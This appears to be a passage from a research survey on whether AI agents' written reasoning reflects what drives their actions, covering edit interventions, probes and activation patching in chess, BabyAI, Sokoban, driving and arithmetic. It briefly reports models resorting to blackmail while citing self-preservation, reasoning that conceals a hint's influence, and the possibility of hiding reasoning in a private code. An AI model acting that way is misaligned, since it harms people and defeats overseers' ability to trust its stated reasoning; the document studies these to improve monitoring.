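Kim and colleagues also tested whether the action depends on the text, which is the third question. When they changed the order of the stated win rates, the model rewarded for its claims chose a different move in 94% of positions, compared with 42% for the model rewarded only for its move. The first model therefore uses the numbers it writes. But it could have chosen a move first, given that move the highest win rate, and then read its choice back from the text. The consistency reward would encourage this just as much as a real comparison. The win rates would then influence the move without describing how the model evaluated the position, so the fourth question, faithfulness, remains unanswered.

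### Can a reader recover the move from its explanation?

*Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (Parfenova, 2026) tested explanations from models without special chess training. In the main experiment, GPT-4.1-mini chose and explained moves in 200 endgame puzzles. Parfenova then removed the move notation from each explanation and asked a second model, the decoder, to infer the move from the position and the remaining text. The decoder should be able to identify the move if the explanation gives reasons specific to it.

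With GPT-4.1-mini as its own decoder, the test recovered the chosen move in 38% to 40% of cases, depending on the style of explanation, and the correct move in 6% to 9%. The rate for correct moves is low largely because GPT-4.1-mini rarely chose them. The rate for chosen moves may be too high, since the same model could choose the same move again from the position alone. Two other decoders recovered the chosen move in only 6% to 10% of cases.

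In controls on 50 of the puzzles, the text left after masking contributed little. Llama-3.3-70B recovered the chosen move in 4.7% of cases from the position alone and in 7.3% with the masked explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. With the move notation left in, it recovered the move in 68.0% of cases.

This behavioral test measures consistency and is stricter than checking whether an explanation names the move that follows. A poor result doesn't prove that the explanation is unfaithful, because the masking may remove real reasons and the decoder may be too weak at chess to use the ones that remain.

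In Parfenova's token-level test, Qwen2.5-32B assigned a probability to every legal move, with and without an explanation by GPT-4.1-mini. Masked explanations did not reliably help it favour the correct move, and explanations from unrelated puzzles made it worse. The share of puzzles where the correct move was among its top three fell from 42% to 26% with short unrelated explanations, and from 40% to 22% with unrelated explanations that calculated variations.

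The irrelevant text clearly affected Qwen's preferences, which resembles an answer to the third question. But GPT-4.1-mini, not Qwen, wrote the explanations. As Parfenova acknowledges, the test does not examine GPT-4.1-mini's computation, so it can't show whether that model's moves depended on its explanations.

Using suitable chess vocabulary did not guarantee a good move either. In rook endings, the decoder recovered 52% of the chosen moves when the explanation mentioned a concept typical of such endings and 40% when it did not. The chosen moves were correct less often when the explanation mentioned such a concept (9%) than when it did not (14%), though only 35 explanations lacked one.

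### Models that have seen only chess

GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen learned from huge collections of text that probably included chess commentary, so a plausible explanation from them could be an imitation of how people write about chess. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) ruled this out in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* by controlling every stage of training. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters from scratch on records of human games, using a vocabulary of 81 tokens. They also removed every game that passed through a position in their later training or test puzzles, so the models could not have memorized how those positions continued.

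The models' written reasoning consists only of moves. To create training examples, the researchers had a 200-million-parameter model sample possible continuations from each puzzle, and arranged them as a tree. Stockfish then selected the best continuation as the answer. The examples omit the scores behind that choice. A model trained on them can list the right move among its candidates, but the format doesn't let it explain why that move is better.

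One published trace lists a knight retreat, then a queen move marked as checkmate, and then the opponent's capture of the queen, which is impossible after checkmate. The model then gives the correct answer, an immediate checkmate by the queen. Because the trace contains only moves, a program can find such errors without a language model as judge.

Reinforcement learning rewarded only complete, correct solutions, but the reasoning also improved. In the two runs that Shen and colleagues examined most closely, the models proposed better moves for both sides, listed the correct move among their candidates more often, and more often chose the best candidate they had listed. The first two changes are improvements in accuracy, as judged by the engine, and the third is an improvement in consistency. The models searched more widely but not more deeply, and still struggled with continuations of more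 than five moves.

This differs from Kim and colleagues' results, and from the mazes, where the effect of reward training on valid traces varied. One possible reason is that a list of candidate moves helps the model choose its answer, whereas the model can leave out a sentence about win rates and still find the move.

The setup also allows a more precise measurement of preferences. For each puzzle, the researchers sampled 128 traces and averaged the probability of each move:

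P(move) ≈ (1/128) × [P(move given trace 1) + … + P(move given trace 128)].

Suppose a move has an average probability of 50% across traces. If its probability is 50% after every trace, the choice of trace makes no difference to it. If its probability is 90% after half of the traces and 10% after the rest, the move varies greatly with the text. The average is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires the individual terms.

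Shen and colleagues used the averages to study what reinforcement learning changes. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes brought a correct move with a probability below 5% into the top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves.

They found more direct evidence on the third question by editing the reasoning of models that had not yet had reinforcement learning. When they replaced the opponent's moves in a trace with the puzzle's actual replies and let the model continue, it solved more puzzles on the first attempt. The models therefore use at least some of what they write. But models trained to answer without any trace did better still on the first attempt, so such a network can also find moves without writing out candidate lines.

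## Changing the stated reasoning to see whether the action follows

Editing an agent's stated reasoning is the most direct way to test whether its action depends on that reasoning. When Kim and colleagues reordered the win rates in a chess model's text, the model trained with rewards for its claims nearly always chose a different move. If the action changes in the way we would predict from the edited text, the text can steer the agent. But a badly chosen edit can make the text look more or less important than it is, and even a clean result doesn't show that the text states everything that led to the action.

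### One edit in the grey-box mission

Consider a Thought Cloning agent at step 3 of the mission to pick up the grey box. It has seen the whole first room and writes "open red door to explore". To give it a real choice, we add another unlocked door, a blue one. The test then works as follows:

1. Save the state of the simulator and the agent's memory, so that every run starts with the same observation.
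2. Replace "red" with "blue" before the sentence reaches the Action Generator.
3. Let the agent continue, and record which door it opens first.
4. Return to the saved state and repeat the run with a harmless rewording, such as "explore by opening red door".

Suppose we do this in 100 such rooms, where the agent always opens the red door if we don't intervene. The counts below are invented.

| Sentence given to the agent | Opens blue door | Opens red door | Opens neither |
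|---|---|---|---|
| "open blue door to explore" | 80 | 12 | 8 |
| "explore by opening red door" | 5 | 92 | 3 |

The effect of the edit is the difference between the two rates of switching to the blue door:

effect = 80/100 − 5/100 = 0.75.

With 100 runs of each kind, the margin of error is about ±0.09. The reworded runs serve as a control, because any change to the text might disturb the agent. If the agent had switched doors in 60 of the reworded runs, the effect would be only 0.20, and disturbance alone could explain most of the switching.

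An agent might show an effect of 0.75 because it follows the sentence completely in three rooms out of four and ignores it in the fourth, or because it weighs the sentence against other information in every room. The effect therefore does not mean that the sentence supplies three quarters of the agent's reasons.

The result also depends on how long the edit lasts. A Thought Cloning agent writes a new sentence at every step, and reaching a door takes several steps. If we edit only one sentence, the agent may write "open red door to explore" at the next step and turn back. If we keep the edited sentence in place until the agent opens a door, we learn whether the Action Generator follows that sentence, but not whether the Thought Generator would have kept generating the new plan.

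Each part of the sentence should be edited separately. If we change "to explore" to "to complete open mission", the agent should still go to the red door, so its choice of door can't show whether it used the stated purpose. The edit should instead change what the agent does after reaching the door, since the bot looks into the next room only when it is exploring. An agent that looks into the room in both cases may be using the colour word while ignoring the stated purpose.

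Hu and Clune did not run this test. They replaced the agent's sentences only with the bot's, which normally fit the scene.

### How an edit can mislead

An edit can contradict what the agent sees. Suppose we had written "open green door to explore" instead. The green door is locked and the agent has no key. If the agent still went to the red door, it might be ignoring its sentences, or it might normally use them but reject this one for conflicting with the scene.

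Two studies of the robot model DeepThinkVLA found different effects from changing its reasoning. Trinh and colleagues chose tasks where language alone determines the goal, and supplying the correct reasoning repaired much of the damage from a wrong instruction. Across a wider set of 40 tasks, corrupted reasoning did most of its harm in tasks of this kind. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) instead reversed claims about what the robot was doing, changing "is now holding" to "is now not holding" or "grasp" to "release". These edits did not move the robot's actions in the intended direction, and it still completed 91 of 100 episodes with the action word reversed. The model may rely on its text for what the camera can't show, such as which object the user wants, and on the camera for whether it is holding something. This would fit both results, but it is a guess.

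An edit can also be unlike anything the model would write. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Thought Branches*, using scenarios where language models sometimes resort to blackmail. They inserted sentences that might deter the model, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Sentences written by hand, by other models, or by the same model in another context had almost no effect on the outcome. The researchers then had the model itself produce many possible next sentences and inserted one with the intended meaning. These sentences had much larger effects, sometimes eliminating the blackmail.

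Sampling the edit from the model makes it more natural but gives the researcher less control. A sampled sentence that expresses doubt may also begin a different plan, so its effect may not come from the doubt alone. This problem is easier to avoid in BabyAI, because the agent learned the sentence "open blue door to explore" from the bot.

If a researcher deletes a step, the model may also write the same idea again a few sentences later, which makes the step seem unimportant. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the text. Every type of sentence had seemed about equally important when they removed a sentence only once, but removing the idea completely showed that sentences that formed a plan were important and statements about self-preservation had a negligible effect. The models had cited their own survival when they chose blackmail, but apparently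 did not need that reason to choose it.

The timing of an edit also matters. In their grid-world experiments, Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with partial reasoning from another that had led to a different action. Across 396 such pairs, the model gave an average probability of 60% to 67% to the action that matched the borrowed reasoning, depending on where they cut the text, and 13% to 17% to the action it had originally chosen for the prompt. In a separate experiment with local edits, the text had less influence once the model strongly preferred an action. A test that uses only late edits could therefore make the reasoning look unimportant even if it had shaped the decision earlier.

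These problems mostly make the words seem less important than they are. An edit can also make them seem more important than they are if it disrupts the model's usual way of working. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studied when an assistant should join a group conversation. The model, Qwen3-8B, reasons in text and then decides whether to speak or stay silent. Without reasoning, it decides to speak almost every time, so any disruption pushes it towards speaking, and a changed decision doesn't necessarily mean that it used the missing content. Cutting its reasoning off halfway changed 27.7% of its decisions, while replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. The researchers compared these two conditions to isolate the effect of the content. Keeping half of the real reasoning preserved 12.6 percentage points more of the original decisions than filler did, a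 modest but statistically reliable effect.

### Edits with a predictable result

If a known program produces the intermediate steps, a researcher can calculate exactly what an edit to them should do. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, to write out two such procedures, long multiplication and dynamic programming. Dynamic programming solves a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones.

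In long multiplication, the model wrote down every digit and carry, then added up the partial results. One problem included the step 8493 × 7, and the researchers changed its first carry from 2 to 4. The next calculation should then be 9 × 7 + 4 = 67 instead of 9 × 7 + 2 = 65. The model wrote the product that follows from the changed carry, 59,471, instead of the correct product, 59,451.

They repeated this with 9,999 multiplications of two four-digit numbers. In each, they changed one value, deleted everything after it, and had the model finish the calculation. The new value had as many digits as the old one, and longer numbers kept their first digit, so the edits looked plausible. They counted an edit as successful if the model's output matched the result of continuing correctly from the changed value.

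| Result | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the calculated result | 7,383 | 73.8% |
| Took a shortcut that bypassed the changed value | 1,291 | 12.9% |
| Added the partial results incorrectly | 767 | 7.7% |
| Wrote a partial result that conflicted with its digits | 496 | 5.0% |
| Other errors | 62 | 0.6% |

The 73.8% may understate how often the model used the changed carry. If the model used it but then made a mistake in the addition, its output would still count as a failure.

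Edits are more revealing when the model takes a shortcut. The researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9 in the working for 7967 × 1000. The model adjusted the next digit to fit but still gave the product as 7,967,000. When multiplying by 1, it seems to copy the number instead of assembling the result from the digits it has written. Nobody could have noticed this from the unedited text, because the digits would have been correct and led to the right product, even though the model didn't use them.

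In the dynamic-programming task, the model had to find the path through a grid of numbers with the largest sum, moving only right or down. For each cell, it wrote the largest total of any path to that cell, which is the cell's number plus the larger of the totals above and to the left. Edits succeeded more often here than in multiplication, but some of those successes may not require the model to use the edit. Suppose the grid has 15 and 30 in its top row and 40 and 20 in its bottom row. The totals are 15 and 45 in the top row and 55 and 75 in the bottom row. If we change the 45 to 42, the last total is still 55 + 20 = 75, whether or not the model uses the edit. A stricter test would count only edits that should change the answer.

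Zhu and colleagues also found that the model needed the intermediate results of a multiplication, but not the explanation that made them readable. It did about as well as before when they trained it on multiplications without words such as "digit" and "carry". It also did about as well when they stored the intermediate results as vectors, which are lists of numbers that people can't read as text.

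### A theorem about when the text must matter

For some tasks, a mathematical proof can show that an accurate model must be using the text it writes. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a limit on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer produces each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers. A longer input adds computation within each layer but does not add layers, so a single pass can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence. The model gains another pass when it writes a token and reads it back.

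He and colleagues define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any computation of fixed depth can reach. A task is serial if its ceiling stays below 100% on long inputs, and maximally serial if the ceiling is no better than guessing.

Suppose a model has to name the final orientation of an object with 60 possible orientations, such as a dodecahedron, after a sequence of rotations. If the model writes down the orientation after each rotation, every step is an easy calculation, but if it answers immediately, it has to combine all the rotations in one pass. This task is equivalent to the paper's main example, the word problem for a mathematical group called A₅. Guessing gives the right answer one time in 60, or about 1.7%.

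An erasing intervention replaces the finished chain of thought with something that doesn't depend on it, such as filler, random tokens or a copy of the question. Producing the replacement takes a fixed number of steps, and answering takes one more pass. The whole procedure therefore has a fixed depth, so its accuracy can't exceed the ceiling. It follows that

accuracy lost by erasing ≥ accuracy with the chain − ceiling.

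If a model scores 90% on a task where no transformer can score above 40% without a chain of thought, erasing its chain must lower its score by at least 50 percentage points. This holds however the model was trained, because the 40% ceiling is a limit on what any transformer can compute.

In experiments on the A₅ task, small transformers trained to write the intermediate results solved every problem length tested, up to 128 elements. When the researchers erased these results, accuracy fell to 1.5–1.9%. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, erasing the intermediate results reduced accuracy from 71–80% to less than 2%.

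Even for this task, the theorem's ceiling rests on an unproved conjecture in complexity theory and applies only to sufficiently long inputs. An eight-layer transformer with no chain of thought still solved 89% of problems with 64 elements. Other tasks may not be serial. In BabyAI, for example, the behavioral cloning agent solved most missions without writing anything.

Where the theorem applies, it rules out one kind of unfaithfulness. A model that beats the ceiling can't have worked out all its answers before it began writing and then used the text only to justify them. But, as He and colleagues note, their theorems don't require the chain to be faithful or readable. A model could record each orientation in a private code, or hide the useful tokens among paragraphs of irrelevant prose. Erasing the text removes all of it at once, so it can't show which words the model relied on.

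### Faithfulness defined by intervention

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues make intervention part of the definition of faithfulness. Their driving planner writes a description of the scene (w₁), a justification (w₂) and a manoeuvre (w₃), then outputs a path for the car (a). They call such a planner mechanistically faithful if each stage affects the path only through the stages after it. For the manoeuvre, this means that

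p(a | set w₃ to w′, with observation o) = p(a | w′),

where "set" means that a researcher overwrites what the planner wrote. If someone changes "lane keeping" to "turn right", the car must turn right, and the camera image must have no separate route by which it could restore the original plan.

The definition is too strict for most agents if taken literally. "Turn right" doesn't specify how sharply the road bends, so a planner also needs the image to plot a path. A BabyAI agent likewise needs its observations to walk to the door named in its sentence. The definition is more useful as an ideal an agent can approach, at least for the choices its words describe.

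Foutter and colleagues consider the definition impractical to optimize directly, so during training they check consistency instead. A second model judges whether five pairs are consistent: the image and the scene description, the description and the justification, the justification and the manoeuvre, the path and the manoeuvre, and the path and the justification. They prove that a mechanistically faithful planner must pass every check, assuming the judge makes no mistakes. In the proof, each stage comes from the one before it, so neighbouring stages agree, and therefore stages further apart agree too.

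The proof also holds only if the words keep their ordinary meaning, which the equation does not guarantee. A planner that always turned right after writing "turn left" would satisfy the equation for w₃, because its words would fully control its path, but it would fail the consistency check.

A planner can pass the checks even if its text has no effect on its actions, because one part can write the text while another chooses the path, as in the BabyAI agent with an attached commentator. In a car, one part might write "cyclist ahead, slow down" while an unconnected part applies the brakes. If a researcher changed the text to "road clear, keep speed", the car would still brake.

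On held-out drives in Germany, 61.4% of outputs from the planner trained with the consistency reward passed every check, compared with 43.4% for a version rewarded only for accurate paths. The improvement means fewer contradictions, but it doesn't show that the text has more control over the car.

The researchers also added hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, to 66 images shown to the planner. The planner trained for consistency responded appropriately in both its reasoning and its path in five scenes, compared with three for the version rewarded only for accurate paths. The difference is small, and this kind of test can't show whether the path depends on the written reasoning or whether each responds separately to the hazard.

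### Rewarding dependence on the text

If an edit can measure dependence, it might seem natural to reward a model for it. Mendi and Bent tried this with their conversation model, using reinforcement learning with the reward

r = correct × (1 + 0.3 × dep).

Here "correct" is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one, and "dep" is 1 if cutting the reasoning short would have changed the decision. A right decision earned 1.3 if it depended on the complete reasoning and 1 if it didn't. They trained three models with this reward and three with a reward for correct decisions alone, then used the filler comparison to measure how much each model depended on the content of its reasoning.

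| Model | Dependence on content, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.6 |
| Rewarded for correct decisions only (three runs) | 4.6, −7.0, 11.0 |
| Also rewarded for dependence (three runs) | 8.0, 11.0, 6.3 |

The reward did not measurably increase dependence. All three models that received it scored slightly below the original model, and the differences between runs were larger than any difference between the rewards. If the researchers had done only one run of each kind, they could have compared 8.0 with −7.0 and concluded that the new reward worked.

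Mendi and Bent think the reward failed because it lacked the filler control. A model could earn the bonus by becoming sensitive to any interruption, without relying more on the content of its reasoning. They suggest a reward that controls for this, but even that might not produce faithful text. A model could choose its action internally, write it down and then read it back, like the chess model rewarded for its claims.

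Attempts in driving and robotics have been no more encouraging so far. Foutter and colleagues trained a version of their planner with a reward based on swapping in justifications and manoeuvres from other examples. In Germany, 43.9% of its outputs passed every consistency check, compared with 43.4% for a version rewarded only for accurate paths. These checks don't directly measure whether the action depends on the reasoning, so the swaps may have had an effect that the checks missed. DeepThinkVLA was also trained with reinforcement learning meant to tie its actions to its reasoning, but *When Reasoning Helps Action* found that correcting its reasoning did not reliably correct its behavior.

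### Causes that the text leaves out

Even when an agent follows every edit to its stated reasoning, something else may have determined what it wrote. Macar and colleagues showed this with multiple-choice questions that included a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They found 40 questions where the hint made the model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, at least 10 percentage points more likely to give the hinted answer. For each question, they selected a chain of thought that reached that answer without mentioning the hint.

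They then removed the hint from the question, gave the model the first few sentences of this reasoning, and had it finish the reasoning 100 times. They repeated this with more and more of the original sentences. The model gave the hinted answer more often as it received more of these sentences, and the rate usually rose gradually instead of jumping at one sentence.

The hint was no longer there, so the text was clearly steering the answer. But the hint had shaped the text through many small choices about which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. For example, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. A test that edited only the reasoning would correctly show that the answer depended on it, but a person reading that reasoning would not learn that the professor's opinion had influenced the answer.

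The same thing could happen in the grey-box mission. If the agent goes to whichever door the edited sentence names, the edit shows that the sentence controls the choice of door. It doesn't show why the agent originally wrote "red". The agent may have written it only because the red door was nearest. To find out, a researcher can change the room and see when the sentence changes, or look inside the network that wrote it.

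## Reading plans from an agent's internal activations

Researchers can look for a plan in an agent's activations, h, to learn why it wrote a particular sentence, and then edit the activations to see whether the agent uses that plan. The most convincing example so far is an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. But that agent has no teacher and writes no sentences, so researchers could compare its plan only with its later moves.

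### Training a probe

Suppose we want to know whether a Thought Cloning agent represents the BabyAI bot's current subgoal. We run the agent on many missions, record its activations at every step, and label each step with the subgoal that the bot would hold in the same situation. A linear probe then gives every possible subgoal k a score,

score_k = v_k · h,

which means that it multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. It predicts the subgoal with the highest score. Training adjusts only the weights v_k, not the agent's network, and we test the probe on missions that were not in its training data.

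A probe could predict the subgoal accurately even if the agent doesn't represent it, because the activations usually contain information about the room, and a powerful probe could learn the bot's rules and apply them to that information. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same doubt about Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Li and colleagues decoded the full board from its activations, but they used nonlinear probes, which might have computed the board themselves. Nanda and colleagues then showed that a linear probe was enough if it classified squares as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white.

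Besides limiting the probe's capacity, researchers can train the same probe on the raw observation. If it does equally well, the probe gains nothing from using the activations instead. They can also train it on activations from a copy of the network with random weights. Such a network already mixes information from different parts of the input, which can make a label easier to predict without any learning by the network.

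Even then, the agent may not use what the probe finds, which could be only a trace of the words it has just written.

### A Sokoban agent without a teacher

In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a single push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that learned the game through reinforcement learning on 900,000 levels. The agent had no planning algorithm and no simulator for trying out moves, but it solved 97.3% of new levels. Its network has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the 8 by 8 board. The network updates these numbers in three rounds, called ticks, before each move.

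Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent might store its plan square by square. They defined two labels for each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each label can be up, down, left, right or never. With no planner to supply the labels, they ran the agent for 3,000 episodes and labelled the squares by what it later did.

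The smallest probes used only one square's 32 numbers, so they needed just 160 weights. Since the agent never revisits most squares, a probe could be right most of the time by always predicting "never". The researchers therefore calculated an F1 score for each value,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the probe's predictions of that value that are correct, and R is the share of true cases that it finds. The macro F1 is the average over the five values. A probe that always predicted "never" could score at most 0.2. Their scores for the individual values give the following averages for the middle layer.

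| Input to the probe | Agent's direction | Box's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Observation, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Activations, one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Observation, 3 by 3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Activations, 3 by 3 squares | 0.89 | 0.95 |

Adding the neighbouring squares helped the activation probes only slightly, which suggests that the agent stores its plan for a square at that square. Comparing these probes with probes trained on the observation is somewhat unfair, because one square's activations already combine information from elsewhere on the board. An untrained network would be a better control. Bush and colleagues came close to this by training new probes on copies of the agent saved early in its training. The scores rose as the agent learned, so the network's design alone can't explain them.

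The researchers also trained probes to predict which action the agent would take one to ten steps later. These probes used a whole layer and had 10,240 weights, but did only a little better than probes trained on the observation. The agent seems to store the routes it plans to take, but not when it will make each move. If the researchers had looked only for the timing of moves, they could have wrongly concluded that the agent had no plan.

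### How the plan develops

Bush and colleagues watched the plan form by making the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 ticks of computation before it could act. The decoded plan became a better predictor of the agent's later behavior over those ticks. The board had not changed, so the improvement must have come from the network's own computation.

The decoded routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, and several often grew at once. In one level, the plan initially routed a box down a corridor, where it would have cut the agent off from another box. A few ticks later, the plan changed to a longer route that kept the corridor clear. The researchers see such revisions as signs that the agent evaluates its plans, though this evidence comes from selected examples.

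They also built levels with a box and a target at the far end of a corridor, and another box beside a target at its entrance. Pushing the nearer box straight onto its target blocks the corridor. When the corridor was two squares long, the agent solved at least half of the levels without any idle steps, but when it was 14 squares long, the agent needed three idle steps to solve that many. We would expect this from a search that works backward from the far end, a few squares at a time.

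Other researchers reached similar conclusions about the same type of agent. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) also found that the plan improves with more computation. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) identified channels that directly represent a tendency to move in a particular direction, with each channel holding one number per square. It also worked out much of the mechanism that extends the plan.

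### Editing the plan

Bush and colleagues then used the probe's weights to change the plan. To make the agent represent a square as "left", for example, they added the weights for "left" to that square's activations:

h′ = h + v_left.

They tested this in levels where the agent normally takes a short route instead of a long one. They added the weights for "never" along the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels where the routes were for the agent itself and another 200 where they were for a box. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

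| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe weights | Agent's path, random | Box's path, probe weights | Box's path, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors succeeded fairly often, and their success rates varied widely, so merely disturbing the network sometimes diverts the agent. But the probe's weights worked much better. In the examples the researchers examined, the decoded plan also switched to the long route, which suggests that the agent changed course because its plan had changed.

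Further tests showed that information can be easy to decode where it has little effect. In the levels with a corridor, Bush and colleagues edited the box plan so that the agent would push the nearer box out of the way. In layer 2, where the box plan was easiest to decode, these edits worked no better than adding random vectors, although editing the agent's own path in the same layer worked well. A second agent, with nine layers, represented its box plan clearly in layers 6 to 8. Editing worked much better in layer 6 than in layer 8, even though the probe was slightly more accurate in layer 8. They suggest that this agent stores the plan in all three layers but revises it only in layer 6.

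When future moves are the standard, a mismatch between the decoded plan and what the agent later does may mean that the probe is wrong, or that the agent considered a route and dropped it. Bush and colleagues favour the second explanation for many of the errors, but there is no record of the agent's plans to confirm it. Future moves also cannot distinguish between plans that lead to the same behavior, such as those of the BabyAI bot and the key-first planner in the grey-box mission.

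### Plans before and after written reasoning

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies whether an agent that writes before it acts has a plan before it starts writing. The study used GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI. The model received a complete grid as text, reasoned briefly, and chose one move towards a goal. The researchers recorded its activations just before the reasoning and just before the answer, then trained a decoder to predict up to ten upcoming moves from each recording.

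The decoder was a small transformer, so it could in principle have solved the grid itself. To make this less likely, the researchers had it predict all the moves at once, without building on its own earlier predictions. They also compared decoders with one, two and four layers. If the decoder had been finding the route itself, the four-layer version should have done best, but the two-layer version did best overall.

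The decoder predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time from the activations before the reasoning and 66.5% of the time from those after it, compared with 25% for guessing. The later activations were also better for predicting up to four moves in a row. The earlier ones were better for five or more, though the decoder got all of the first five moves right only 7.3% of the time. The accuracy of a separate probe for the grid's layout fell from 75% before the reasoning to 60% after it.

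Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts what the model's activations represent from the general layout and longer plans towards the next move. On this view, the model has a rough preference before it writes its reasoning and settles on a move while writing it. That fits Okcu and colleagues' finding that a model's preference typically settled about halfway through its reasoning.

The percentages probably understate what the model has worked out. By the time it answers, its probability for the chosen move is close to 100%, yet the decoder identified that move only two thirds of the time. The decoder may miss just as much before the reasoning. The results for longer sequences are harder to interpret because the model reasoned again before every move and may not have chosen the fifth move at either point. Random guessing is also a weak baseline for sequences, since a decoder could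 beat it by learning that routes often continue in a straight line.

The later activations also come after the written reasoning, so if the text ends with a decision to go right, the decoder may be detecting those words instead of a separate internal plan. A decoder trained on the text alone would help distinguish the two, but the researchers did not include one.

They tested whether the activations control the move. They made a second version of each grid with the agent or goal in a different place, so that a different move was best, and copied activations from one run to the other. Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, even at the positions where the probes had worked. Copying all layers at once changed it, but only at the tokens describing the grid or those just before the answer. The model may spread the relevant information over many layers, so that the unedited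 layers outweigh the edited one.

### Moving activations into a run without reasoning

In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (April 2026) copied activations from a run with written reasoning into one without it. They used school arithmetic problems, which Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning and 8.7% of the time when told to give only a number. They took the activations for a single token of the reasoning, at one layer, copied them to the end of the number-only prompt, and let the model continue. They repeated this for every token and about half of the layers.

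At least one copy led to the right answer on 99.5% of the problems, including most of those where the original reasoning had failed. But each problem had a very large number of attempts. Averaged over groups of layers, only about 20% to 31% of copies succeeded.

A control experiment makes the 99.5% even less impressive. On 100 problems, the researchers replaced about 65,000 successful copies with random vectors of the same size, and 20.7% still produced the right answer, an average of more than 130 successes per problem. The researchers conclude from the drop to 20.7% that the content of the activations matters. It probably does, but they tested random vectors only where a real copy had already succeeded, so the drop exaggerates the general difference between real and random copies.

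The copied activations often made the model ignore the instruction and write out a solution. When it wrote full reasoning, it was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% when it gave only an answer. One problem asked how long 720 grams of food would last three cats that each eat 60 grams twice a day. The model's original reasoning counted only one cat and gave six days. After the researchers copied the activations for the word "need", the model wrote a new calculation, 720 / (3 × 120), and reached the correct answer of two days.

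When the model had enough room to write, the best single location in the first quarter of the reasoning worked for 71% to 80% of problems. When it could write fewer than 25 tokens, the last quarter did best, though only after a search over at least 50 locations. Early activations may start a solution that the model still has to complete in writing, while later ones are more likely to contain the answer itself. The success of early tokens therefore doesn't show that the model had solved the problem before it began to reason.

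### Translating an internal plan into sentences

Probes usually predict labels from a fixed list. In *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language*, Barker and Leonetti (2026) instead trained a network to turn an agent's internal forecasts into sentences. Their system, Somniloquy, is based on Dreamer, an agent that learns a world model to predict how its internal state will change after each move. Running this model forward produces a latent plan, a sequence of predicted states and moves represented as numbers that people can't read.

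A program called a narrator used the simulator's true state to describe what happened in recorded episodes. The translator was trained to produce the same descriptions from the agent's internal states. In the standard version, this training also changed the world model to make its states easier to translate. A version that left the world model unchanged translated about as well.

Barker and Leonetti scored each translation by having the agent carry out the plan, usually 16 steps, and comparing the translation with the narrator's account of what happened. They used BLEU-4, which runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how many sequences of one to four words the two texts share. Scores were consistently high in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, and lower and more variable during training in a simulated kitchen.

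This method doesn't work when chance affects the outcome, because a correct forecast may not come true. For a grid with random teleporters, they translated 30 forecasts from the same starting point and compared how often each outcome appeared with its true probability. They used the total variation distance,

TVD = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …),

where p is the true probability of an outcome and q is its share of the translations. If a teleporter leads to two places equally often, but 21 of the 30 translations give the first, the distance is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. Barker and Leonetti found that the translations matched the true probabilities "somewhat accurately".

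Both measures compare the translation with what actually happens, not with the latent plan. If the world model wrongly predicts that the agent will collect wood, a faithful translation would mention the wood and score lower, while a translator that had learned what usually happens might omit it and score higher. Barker and Leonetti acknowledge that they can't separate translation errors from world model errors.

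The forecast also may not produce the agent's moves. In ordinary play, the agent chooses each move directly from its current internal state, without running the world model forward. An accurate translation could therefore describe what the agent expects to do but not how it chooses.

### Three comparisons in one experiment

With a known planner, a researcher can compare the teacher's plan (z), the agent's words (w) and its activations (h) in the same experiment. Comparing z with w shows whether the agent describes its teacher's plan accurately. Comparing z with h shows whether the activations carry that plan. Comparing w with h shows whether the agent's words match the plan its activations carry, and is the closest of the three to a test of faithfulness.

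For example, at step 5 of the grey-box mission, only the locked green door is left and the bot's next subgoal is to fetch the green key. We would probe the Action Generator because it is the network that chooses the move. The table assumes that the probe is accurate and that edits have confirmed that the agent uses the decoded subgoal.

| Agent's sentence | Subgoal decoded from h | Interpretation |
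|---|---|---|
| "pickup green key to open green door" | Fetch green key | The words match both the teacher's plan and the agent's own |
| "pickup green key to open green door" | Explore | The agent repeats the teacher's plan but follows another |
| "explore unseen area" | Explore | The agent faithfully describes a plan that differs from the teacher's |
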